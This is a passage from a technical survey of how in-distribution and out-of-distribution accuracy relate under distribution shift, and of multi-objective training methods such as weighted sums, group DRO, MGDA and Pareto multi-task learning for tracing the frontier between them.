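| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in nearly the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
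| FMoW (satellite images, 2002 to 2013) | images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (animal photographs), pretrained networks | photographs from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | photographs from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The rescaling is the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Suppose the line on the rescaled axes passes through zero with a slope of 0.7. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy then has 75.8% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% has 91.9%. The same relation would be a curve on ordinary axes. Each additional point of ID accuracy comes with about 0.8 more OOD points on average between 50% and 84.1% ID accuracy, and about 1.2 more between 84.1% and 97.7%. Because the transform preserves order, it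 doesn't change which models dominate which.

Miller and colleagues also varied one factor at a time. Changing a model's size or regularisation, stopping its training earlier, or training it on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 data moved the model along the line. On such a shift, these adjustments raise or lower ID and OOD accuracy together, so they cannot trade one for the other.

Pretraining (training a network on other data before the task itself) sometimes changed the line. ImageNet-pretrained networks stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images but followed a different one for the animal photographs. Networks trained only on ImageNet, which Miller and colleagues applied to CIFAR-10 without further training, lay on a line closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. A model's effective robustness is how far its OOD accuracy lies above the baseline trend. If every model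 lies exactly on one of two rising lines, only the best model on each line can be on the frontier, so the frontier has at most two points.

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of lymph node tissue images from several hospitals, in which a model must detect tumours. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and differ mainly in staining and imaging. Networks with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, reduced it considerably.

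### Why the points can lie on a line

Miller and colleagues describe a simple model in which a line is almost inevitable. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and given the label, the input is drawn from a Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random unit vector, and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$.

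A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. For inputs with label 1, this score has mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so the classifier's ID accuracy is $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. The same calculation after the shift gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

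The first term is a straight line through zero, the same for all classifiers. The second term moves individual classifiers off the line. Its last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If the shift is independent of the weights, that cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.003 when $d$ is 100,000, so every classifier lies close to the line.

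The argument depends on the shift being independent of the models. When models rely on colour and the new distribution changes colour, the shift lies along a direction that the models use to different degrees, so the second term is not small and varies between models. Miller and colleagues note that independence can also fail when an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the models, or when pretraining data contain information about the shift.

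The model also predicts a weaker linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy when noise changes the pattern of correlations among input features. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the OOD images had ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images. The theory does not explain every exception, but it shows that a precise linear relationship can come from the kind of shift as well as from the models.

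### Four patterns, none of them falling

Teney and colleagues describe a large follow-up by Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), *Assaying out-of-distribution generalization in transfer learning*. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) networks pretrained on ImageNet on one dataset at a time and tested them on ID and OOD data, using many datasets, architectures and training choices. Their plots fell into four typical patterns.

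| Pattern | Example (training data to OOD data) | Observed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | clip art to sketches | the most accurate ID model |
| Vertical line | sketches to photographs | roughly, the most accurate OOD model |
| Low horizontal line | infographics to quick drawings | roughly, the most accurate ID model |
| No clear trend | one wildlife camera location to another | the upper right edge of the cloud |

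Teney and colleagues interpret the vertical line as a sign of underspecification, because the models have similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy. They attribute the low horizontal line to a shift so severe that nothing the models learned is useful. The list does not include a falling line, and Wenzel and colleagues reported that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness".

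The "roughly" in the table matters because models on a vertical line do not have exactly equal ID accuracy. A one-point difference is hard to see on axes that run from 0% to 100%. If the models with slightly lower ID accuracy have higher OOD accuracy, the frontier contains several models even though the plot appears to show a vertical line.

### A falling pattern on Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, and looked for them. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the Camelyon17 benchmark's creators had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, a linear classifier, with ordinary ERM. They used ten seeds for the retraining and ten training lengths, from 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 models.

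Each of the ten original networks has its own plot. Within a plot, the retraining seed made little difference, but across different numbers of epochs, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose in nearly all cases. The models covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, and the pattern was small enough that some plots had to be enlarged to show it.

To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of the last layer together and penalised them for resembling each other. Let $h$ be the features that the fixed layers compute from an image and $g_i$ the $i$-th copy. The loss is

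$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)^\top \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ is the direction in which a small change to the features would most increase the score of the class that copy $i$ predicts. The second term is large when two copies are sensitive to changes in the same direction, so minimising it pushes the copies to rely on different features. Teney and colleagues chose 24 copies and $\lambda = 10$ because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies. They did one run for each of the earlier 1,000 combinations, which produced 24,000 more models.

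With these models, the falling pattern became obvious for several of the networks. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to some level, then declined as ID accuracy increased further. The frontier runs from the peak down to the model with the highest ID accuracy. It excludes every model on the rising part, because the model at the peak has higher ID and OOD accuracy. The pattern was less clear for other networks, partly because even the diverse models left large areas of the plot empty.

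The ERM models also show the trade-off, though more weakly, so the diversity penalty did not create it. The penalty did produce models that a developer would not get from ordinary training, including some with the highest OOD accuracies. Among the ERM models alone, training length changes accuracy only slightly.

Teney and colleagues then showed how the usual design hides the trade-off. They kept only the ERM models trained for 10 epochs and put all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical line, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Fixing the number of epochs removed the main source of the trade-off. Pooling the networks also hid the decline of a point or two within each network, because overall OOD accuracy differs much more than that between networks. The vertical axis runs from about 45% to 70% in one of the separate plots and from about 65% to 90% in another.

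Plots of Camelyon17 results have therefore shown a shapeless cloud, a vertical line and a falling pattern, depending on which models the researchers trained and how they grouped them. The trade-off is also specific to the models in these experiments, which are linear classifiers on fixed DenseNet features. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge of the task and exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their plots. A developer who can use those methods has no reason to choose any model on this frontier.

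### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the search on five other datasets, using well-known training methods without the diversity penalty. They used ten seeds and recorded ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch. They report inverse patterns between the two on four of the five datasets, but the strength of these patterns varies widely.

The trade-off is clearest in a task where a small language model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, with the ID and OOD abstracts drawn from different periods. Higher OOD accuracy went with lower ID accuracy, both across training methods and across epochs of the same run.

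The trade-off is also clear on Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The link between bird and background reverses between training and test data, so the shift resembles the one in the shape-and-colour example more than an ordinary change of data source. The OOD score is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

Teney and colleagues trained a language model to classify online comments from the CivilComments dataset as toxic or not. When they retrained only the last layer, one model was nearly the best on both ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy. But when they fine-tuned all the layers, the two accuracies peaked at different epochs.

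On yearbook portraits from different decades, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rise together, but there is a small trade-off among the most accurate models, as there is among D, E and F in the invented table. Teney and colleagues argue that this trade-off matters because the best methods compete in that range of accuracy.

The exception is hospital readmission records, where the method that best balanced the two classes in training performed best on both ID and OOD data. Choosing the training length by OOD performance would have helped very little there.

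The count of four in five therefore includes one constructed reversal, one effect that almost disappears when only the last layer is trained, and one small effect at the top of a rising trend. It is good evidence that OOD accuracy sometimes falls as ID accuracy rises, even outside worst-case examples, but it does not show that developers must give up much accuracy under four in five real shifts.

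### Memorising wrong labels

Mislabelled training data can turn a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy into a negative one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that reach zero training error on such data. These networks have to memorise the wrong labels, because the features relevant to the task cannot explain them.

Sanyal and colleagues first experimented with coloured handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as below 5 or not, and colour was a spurious feature whose relation to the label changed in the OOD test set. They flipped a proportion of the training labels and trained networks of different widths until they fitted every label, including the flipped ones. Across the networks, ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but the correlation became negative when there was more.

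The second experiment used satellite images from FMoW, the dataset for which Miller and colleagues had found an $R^2$ of 0.984. Sanyal and colleagues selected the training images so that 90% of them followed a fixed pairing of world region and label, which made region a spurious feature. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned about 400 networks that varied in architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation. They used the standard FMoW OOD test set.

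| Training labels | Spurious link to region | Fits every training label | Relation of ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | yes | yes | positive |
| noisy | yes | yes | negative |
| noisy | yes | no | positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| noisy | no | yes | almost none |

The networks in the third row did not fit all the noisy labels because they were stopped early, regularised more strongly or made narrower. Memorisation, which a developer can avoid, is therefore essential to the explanation. The last row indicates that the spurious feature is also essential in this dataset.

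A theorem for linear classifiers explains the mechanism. Suppose the classifier uses $m$ nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, and the size of each of their weights is between $\tau$ and $M$. The shift changes only these features, and on average it pushes against the classifier's weights with a strength of at least $\gamma$. It then lowers the score of an input by at least $\gamma\tau m$ on average. If an input has a positive score of at most $C$, with $C < \gamma\tau m$, the shift makes the score negative with probability at least

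$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(\gamma\tau m - C)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2 m}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ bounds how much the shift varies in each feature. For example, let all nuisance weights have size 0.1 and let $\gamma = 0.25$. A classifier that uses 40 nuisance features loses about 1 from its score, and one that uses 200 loses about 5. If the shift varies little, an input with a score of 2 keeps its correct label with the first classifier and loses it with the second. Memorising more wrong labels requires more nuisance features, and those features do much less harm on ID data, where nothing pushes them all in the same direction.

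In simulations with 300 features, only one of which was relevant, larger training sets raised ID accuracy whether or not the labels were noisy. But when the labels were noisy, larger training sets lowered OOD accuracy, because adding data of the same quality also added wrong labels for the model to memorise.

These simulations are weaker evidence about a frontier than the image experiments are, because Sanyal and colleagues built a separate shift for each trained classifier, pushing every nuisance feature against the sign of that classifier's weight on it. Two classifiers in the same plot therefore faced different OOD distributions, but dominance requires comparing models on the same distributions. The Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the shift is unrelated to any classifier's weights. Together, the two models show how strongly the relationship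 between ID and OOD accuracy depends on how the shift relates to the classifiers' weights.

The image experiments do use a common OOD test set, but their settings are deliberately strong. A label-noise probability of 0.5 is far higher than a careful developer would accept, and the researchers constructed the link between region and label. OOD accuracy can also fall as ID accuracy rises for reasons other than label noise, since Teney and colleagues found this pattern on Camelyon17 without adding any.

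### What an average over the test set can hide

An OOD test set often mixes several kinds of data, and average accuracy can rise while accuracy on one kind falls. Suppose 60% of the OOD photographs from a wildlife camera are taken in daytime and 40% at night. An older model is right on 70% of the daytime pictures and 60% of the night pictures, for an average of 66%. A newer model, which also has higher ID accuracy, is right on 90% of the daytime pictures and 50% of the night pictures, for an average of 74%. The newer model dominates on a plot of ID accuracy against average OOD accuracy. If accuracy on night pictures is plotted on its own axis, both models are on the frontier, because the older model is more accurate on those pictures.

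Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the OOD test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, uses gradients to find these subsets. Some of the subsets contained more than half of the test set, and their examples shared recognisable content.

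Finding a subset in this way where accuracy falls as models improve proves little, because among thousands of examples there will always be some that the better models happen to get wrong. The subset's size and coherence are more informative. Hard or mislabelled examples can also produce false findings. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the researchers separated out the most miscalculated examples so that they would not mistake difficult cases for spurious correlations.

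An earlier study, cited by Teney and colleagues, showed signs of the same problem. *Deconstructing distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) found a subset of CIFAR images on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. The straightest lines relating ID to OOD accuracy in the results of Miller and colleagues also come from CIFAR-10.

The relation between accuracies on different subgroups can also be nonlinear. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2022) compared these accuracies under subpopulation shift in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance across data subpopulations*. According to Teney and colleagues, the points form a curve in which the two accuracies rise together on one side of a turning point and move in opposite directions on the other. A straight line fitted to all the points would hide the trade-off between subgroups.

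### Whether rising benchmarks test robustness

Most current benchmarks show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues, in their paper on misspecified benchmarks, take this as a sign that the benchmarks lack harmful shifts, rather than that spurious features seldom do harm in practice. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal that a model depends on spurious features, and show that a strong positive correlation should not appear under those conditions.

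In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns that ordinary training on very large datasets does not guarantee accuracy in some critical deployment situations, though researchers tend to assume it does. For example, a model trained mostly on images of cows on pasture and camels on sand may classify any animal on green grass as a cow.

The first version of the paper presented this as a different perspective on the evidence. A revised version goes further and calls the rising lines an artifact of misspecified datasets. That is fair if the benchmark is meant to test methods against spurious features, because a benchmark without a harmful shift is of little use for that. But developers do face shifts such as new camera locations and later satellite images, and for them the rising line is useful. It means that among the models tested, higher ID accuracy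 went with higher accuracy on the shifted data.

### How common inverse patterns are

Nobody has measured how often ID and OOD accuracy conflict, because no study has sampled shifts or models at random. Six of the ten pairs of distributions in the main summary of Miller and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as training data, so they are closer to one case than to six independent ones. Teney and colleagues deliberately looked for cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, partly because earlier work had found none, which did not match their own experience. They say the frequency of such cases is difficult to estimate.

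On popular image benchmarks, OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy across models ranging from very poor to very good. Clear cases where it falls are rarer and tend to appear when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, when networks memorise wrong labels, or when researchers follow a single network through its training. The top few points of accuracy matter most to a developer but have been studied least. On the yearbook portraits, the two accuracies rise together until this range, where there is a small trade-off between them.

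The choice of models can also make a trade-off impossible to observe. In one benchmark that Teney and colleagues discuss, every method was tuned for the highest ID accuracy, and all of them reached 98% to 99%. The reported results showed no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but the tuning would have excluded any model that gave up five points of ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. Training many architectures does not solve this, because different architectures often rely on the same features.

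## Tracing the frontier by training many models

To look for the models that tuning for ID accuracy excludes, a developer can make the loss on each distribution a separate training objective, which turns training into a multi-objective optimisation problem.

Most multi-objective methods for neural networks come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, such as estimating a camera's position and its orientation from the same picture. Here, environments such as hospitals take the place of tasks. A multi-task network usually has a separate output layer for each task, but a network without the hospital as an input must make the same prediction for an X-ray whichever hospital it came from. Results on tasks may therefore not carry over to environments.

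### Weighted sums

Scalarisation turns several objectives into one number to minimise. The most common form is a weighted sum of the risks,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k(f), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

To trace a frontier this way, a developer:

1. chooses a list of weight vectors;
2. trains one model for each, minimising the weighted sum on training data;
3. records each model's risk on held-out data from every distribution;
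4. discards the dominated models.

The earlier regression example illustrates the procedure. The feature $x_2$ is a noisy copy of the label, with noise variance 1 ID and 9 OOD. A model that predicts $(1-a)x_1 + a x_2$ has an ID risk of $(1-a)^2 + a^2$ and an OOD risk of $(1-a)^2 + 9a^2$. With weight $w$ on ID risk and $1-w$ on OOD risk, the weighted sum is lowest at $a = 1/(10 - 8w)$.

| Weight on ID risk | Best $a$ | ID risk | OOD risk |
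|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

All five models are on the frontier. When every weight is positive, a model that minimises the weighted sum cannot be dominated, because any model that dominated it would have a lower sum. The two risks compete in this example, and weighted sums still reach the whole frontier. Sener and Koltun (2018) therefore go too far in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* when they argue that a weighted sum is only valid if the tasks do not compete.

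Evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced models, though. Moving the weight from 0.75 to 1 covers about 86% of the range of OOD risk, and the other three steps cover the rest. A developer who wants models within that 86% has to try more weights between 0.75 and 1. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of distributions. If each weight is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two distributions, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

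Neural network training may stop before it minimizes the weighted sum, and risk on held-out data differs from risk on training data. Some of the trained models will therefore usually be dominated, so the last step is necessary.

### Models that no weighting selects

Weighted sums can also miss models on the frontier. Suppose a developer is choosing among three models and gives weight $w$ to the first distribution.

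| Model | Loss on first distribution | Loss on second distribution | Weighted sum | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | $w$ | 1 |

No model dominates another. But $w$ and $1-w$ add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or less, and either A or C has a lower weighted sum than B. Therefore no choice of weights selects B, but minimising the larger of the two losses does. The example follows a counterexample in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6 and every weighted sum leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

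Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, found the same gap in a continuous problem with the losses

$$f_1(x) = 1 - e^{-\lVert x - c\rVert^2}, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - e^{-\lVert x + c\rVert^2},$$

where $c$ is a fixed vector of length 1. The frontier runs from $(0, 0.98)$ through $(0.63, 0.63)$ to $(0.98, 0)$, so its ends and middle are close to A, B and C. One hundred runs with different weights produced only solutions at the extremes.

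Whether such gaps occur depends on the model class. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the prediction, so averaging two models' predictions gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. If A and C were scored with such a loss, their averaged predictions would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each distribution and would dominate B. In a class that contains all such averages, every model on the frontier minimises some weighted sum, although it may tie with others. A network of fixed size may be unable to reproduce the average of two networks, so the frontier for networks of that size can still have gaps.

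### Minimising the worst loss

A scalarisation that can select B replaces the sum with a maximum. Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises

$$\max_k \ \alpha_k\,\big(R_k(f) - z_k\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on distribution $k$ and $z_k$ is a reference value, usually the lowest risk that any model could reach on that distribution alone. With both reference values at zero, B wins whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that every weakly Pareto-optimal model minimises this quantity for some choice of weights, so varying the weights can reach the entire frontier, including the parts that weighted sums miss.

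The drawback is slow training, because the gradient jumps whenever a different loss becomes the largest. A smooth version avoids the jumps by minimising

$$\mu \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_k (R_k(f) - z_k)}{\mu}\right),$$

which approaches the maximum as $\mu$ goes to zero. The choice of $\mu$ matters. With equal weights and $\mu = 0.1$, B scores 0.37 and the other two models score 0.50, so B wins. With $\mu = 1$, B scores 0.99 and the others 0.97, so the smooth version misses B just as the weighted sum does.

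Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the equal-weight case without reference values. It divides the training data into groups and minimises the highest risk among them,

$$\min_f \max_g \ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_g}[\ell(Y, f(X))].$$

A model's risk on a mixture of groups is the weighted average of its risks on the individual groups, so it cannot exceed the risk on the worst group. Minimising worst-group risk therefore lowers the upper bound on the model's risk under any subpopulation shift among the same groups.

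Group DRO returns one model, which is not always a compromise between ID and OOD accuracy. In the noisy-copy example, OOD risk is higher than ID risk for every model on the frontier, so group DRO, which minimises the larger risk, returns the model with the lowest OOD risk. If one hospital has noisier labels than the others, group DRO may concentrate on that hospital even when little improvement is possible there.

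To train such a model, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group and update it along with the network. At each step, they draw an example from one group, multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1. They then take a gradient step on the network, scaled by the group's weight. For example, if two groups start at 0.5 each and the first has a loss of 1, a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.525 and 0.475. Groups with high losses gain weight until the network improves on them. Updating the weights adds less than 5% to the training time.

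Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and with upweighting, which samples every group equally often, on three datasets. In Waterbirds, each group is a combination of bird type and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men are the rarest group. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

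| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy (ID) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Waterbirds | upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Waterbirds | group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| CelebA | upweighting | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| CelebA | group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | upweighting | 81.2% | 64.8% |
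| MultiNLI | group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, all three models are on the observed frontier, and going from ERM to group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points. Group DRO dominates upweighting on the other two datasets, though the difference in average accuracy is zero on CelebA and tiny on MultiNLI. Upweighting is only one choice of weights, and these results do not rule out that another would do as well as group DRO, especially on Waterbirds, where upweighting comes close.

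### Multiple-gradient descent

Training on a fixed weighted sum can reduce one loss while increasing another. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun adapted to large networks, recalculates the weights at each step so that both losses fall. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two losses. MGDA finds the shortest vector of the form $d = \alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction $-d$. For two losses there is an exact formula,

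$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)^\top g_2}{\lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2},$$

with any value below 0 set to 0 and any value above 1 set to 1.

Take $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. These gradients conflict, since their inner product is $-0.5$, so a step that follows only one of them increases the other loss. The difference $g_2 - g_1$ is $(-1.5, 1)$. Its inner product with $g_2$ is 1.75 and its squared length is 3.25, so $\alpha \approx 0.54$. The common direction is

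$$d \approx 0.54\,(1, 0) + 0.46\,(-0.5, 1) \approx (0.31, 0.46).$$

The inner product of $d$ with each gradient is about 0.31. A step of size 0.1 against $d$ therefore reduces both losses by about 0.031.

An equal-weight step would also reduce both losses here, but it can increase one of them when one gradient is much longer than the other. If $g_2$ is $(-5, 10)$, the plain average is $(-2, 5)$, and a step against it increases the first loss. MGDA puts a weight of about 0.96 on $g_1$, which gives a direction of about $(0.74, 0.44)$, and a step against it reduces both losses equally.

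MGDA stops when the shortest vector is zero, because then no small step improves both losses. Such a point is called Pareto stationary. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary if the losses are smooth and the parameters are unconstrained. But a Pareto stationary model may still be dominated by one further away, much as ordinary gradient descent can stop at a local minimum.

This stopping rule lets MGDA reach models that weighted sums miss. In Lin and colleagues' problem, the two gradients are equal and opposite at the middle of the frontier, so MGDA stops there. The equal-weight sum also has zero gradient at that point, but its value is 1.26, compared with 0.98 at either end. Any small disturbance therefore sends ordinary gradient descent on the sum toward one of the ends.

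MGDA needs a separate backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) for each loss, although Sener and Koltun reduce this to one by using gradients for the network's shared features instead of its parameters. MGDA is also sensitive to noisy gradients. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, point out that a small batch of training examples may not contain every subgroup. For instance, a random batch of 128 Waterbirds images has no waterbirds on land about 22% of the time. Their method averages the gradients over recent batches and ignores parameters with small values, which add noise to the inner products.

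### Spreading models along the frontier

A developer can't control where on the frontier MGDA stops. When Lin and colleagues ran it ten times on their test problem, all the solutions were near the middle of the frontier. Their method, Pareto multi-task learning, divides the space of losses into regions and searches for one model in each.

The developer picks vectors $u_1, \ldots, u_K$ of length 1 that point in different directions. Region $k$ contains the loss vectors that are closer in angle to $u_k$ than to any other, which means that

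$$u_j^\top \mathbf{R}(f) \le u_k^\top \mathbf{R}(f) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Suppose the vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, 1)$. A model with losses of 0.6 and 0.5 has inner products of 0.60, 0.78 and 0.50 with them. The second is the largest, so the model belongs to the middle region. Models in the region of $(0, 1)$ have a low first loss and a high second one. A large entry in a vector therefore permits a large value of the corresponding loss, whereas a large weight in a weighted sum pushes that loss down.

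In the first stage of training, a randomly initialised network takes steps that move its losses into the assigned region. In the second, it takes MGDA-like steps that reduce all the losses, with added constraints that keep them in the region. Without the first stage, the method failed to find solutions near the ends of the frontier. Lin and colleagues show that each step is equivalent to a step on a weighted sum of the losses, with weights that change during training. The searches for different regions can run in parallel.

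The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that this region-based method does not guarantee an exact match to a preference, and that the number of regions has to grow exponentially with the number of tasks. In *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, Mahapatra and Rajan (2021) instead search for a model whose losses match a given ratio exactly, such as an OOD loss twice the ID loss. Their method sometimes lets a loss increase in a controlled way, because a network already close to the frontier may have to give up accuracy on one objective to reach the right ratio.

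The frontier may contain no model with the requested ratio of OOD to ID risk. In the noisy-copy example, every model on the frontier has an OOD risk between 1.1 and 5 times its ID risk, so none has equal risks. A developer usually has to train some models to learn which ratios are possible. Some methods avoid a new training run for every preference by training a single network that takes the preference as an input.

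### Scoring a traced frontier

When two methods each produce several undominated models, researchers often compare the two sets by hypervolume. They choose a reference point $r$ with high losses and measure the volume of the region of loss vectors that are at least as good as $r$ on every loss and that some model in the set matches or beats on every loss. With two losses, this volume is an area. A larger hypervolume means that the models are closer to the true frontier or cover more of it.

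For models A, B and C and the reference point $(1.2, 1.2)$, the area is 0.60. Without B it is 0.44, so B contributes 0.16, or 27% of the total. With the reference point $(2, 2)$, B still contributes 0.16, but that is only 5% of the total of 3.16. With $(1, 1)$, B contributes the whole area, because A and C enclose none. The reference point determines how much a method gains from finding extreme models. Adding models to a set never lowers its hypervolume, so a method that returns 25 models also has an advantage over one that returns a single model.

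### Whether special methods beat weighted sums

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared specialised multi-task optimisers with training on the plain sum of the losses. The plain sum, combined with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, matched or beat the specialised optimisers in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings. The paper's analysis suggests that many of these optimisers act partly as regularisers, so earlier comparisons may have credited them with an effect that a simpler technique can produce.

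The camera experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how a weak baseline can affect such a comparison. The networks estimated the position and orientation of a camera on a moving car. The pairs in brackets are weights for the weighted sums, and region vectors for Pareto multi-task learning.

| Method | Position error | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.25, 0.75) | 9.93 m | 2.18° |
| Weighted sum (0.5, 0.5) | 7.84 m | 2.31° |
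| Weighted sum (0.75, 0.25) | 7.59 m | 2.62° |
| Pareto multi-task learning (0, 1) | 7.29 m | 2.34° |
| Pareto multi-task learning (0.71, 0.71) | 7.72 m | 2.16° |
| Pareto multi-task learning (1, 0) | 8.41 m | 1.77° |

For each weighted-sum model, Pareto multi-task learning produced a model that dominates it. But three weightings are a coarse search, especially when the two losses have different units. More weightings or more regularisation might have closed the gap. A method that learns the weights from each task's uncertainty scored 7.62 m and 2.26°, and no model in the table dominates it.

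Later work has not settled the matter. Chen and colleagues (2025) write that methods that combine gradients usually perform better than methods that adjust weights based on the losses, and that equal weights can leave some tasks with poor results. They also report that most algorithms for learning a whole frontier use weighted sums because these are simple and perform well. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) cites earlier findings that methods for resolving gradient conflicts can harm performance in multi-task learning.

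Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Kurin and colleagues ask how to train one model that does well on all tasks, and a plain sum may be enough for that. But weighted sums cannot always find every trade-off, as the example with models A, B and C shows. A developer facing distribution shift can reasonably start with a weighted sum, using many weights and well-tuned regularisation, and then try a worst-case or region-based method if the results leave a large gap.

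MOSEL, a method by Celik and colleagues, aims to learn the whole frontier with the computation of one ordinary training run. It splits a network in two and feeds a preference vector into the later part. For each batch of data, it draws a random preference vector, combines the losses accordingly and updates both parts in a single backward pass, with a lower learning rate for the later part. On a face dataset, MOSEL took about as long to train as a model with equally weighted losses, while MGDA took three times as long.

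Celik and colleagues prove that a solution of their idealised problem is Pareto stationary. The proof requires one setting of the early layers to be optimal for every preference vector. Training on random preference vectors pushes only the average gradient across them toward zero, which is a weaker condition, so a trained network may not be Pareto stationary for every preference vector.

The experimental results are also mixed. On four datasets with a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, MOSEL's better variant had a higher average hypervolume on test data than an earlier preference-conditioned network, though on one dataset by only 0.001. Adjusting the decision thresholds of a trained classifier gave a clearly lower hypervolume than this variant on one dataset, a clearly higher one on another and about the same on the other two. None of the experiments involved distribution shift.

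### The need for data from the shifted distribution

All of these methods need a loss for each distribution. A developer with labelled target data can include the target loss directly in the weighted sum. Without such data, the developer needs a proxy for the target loss.

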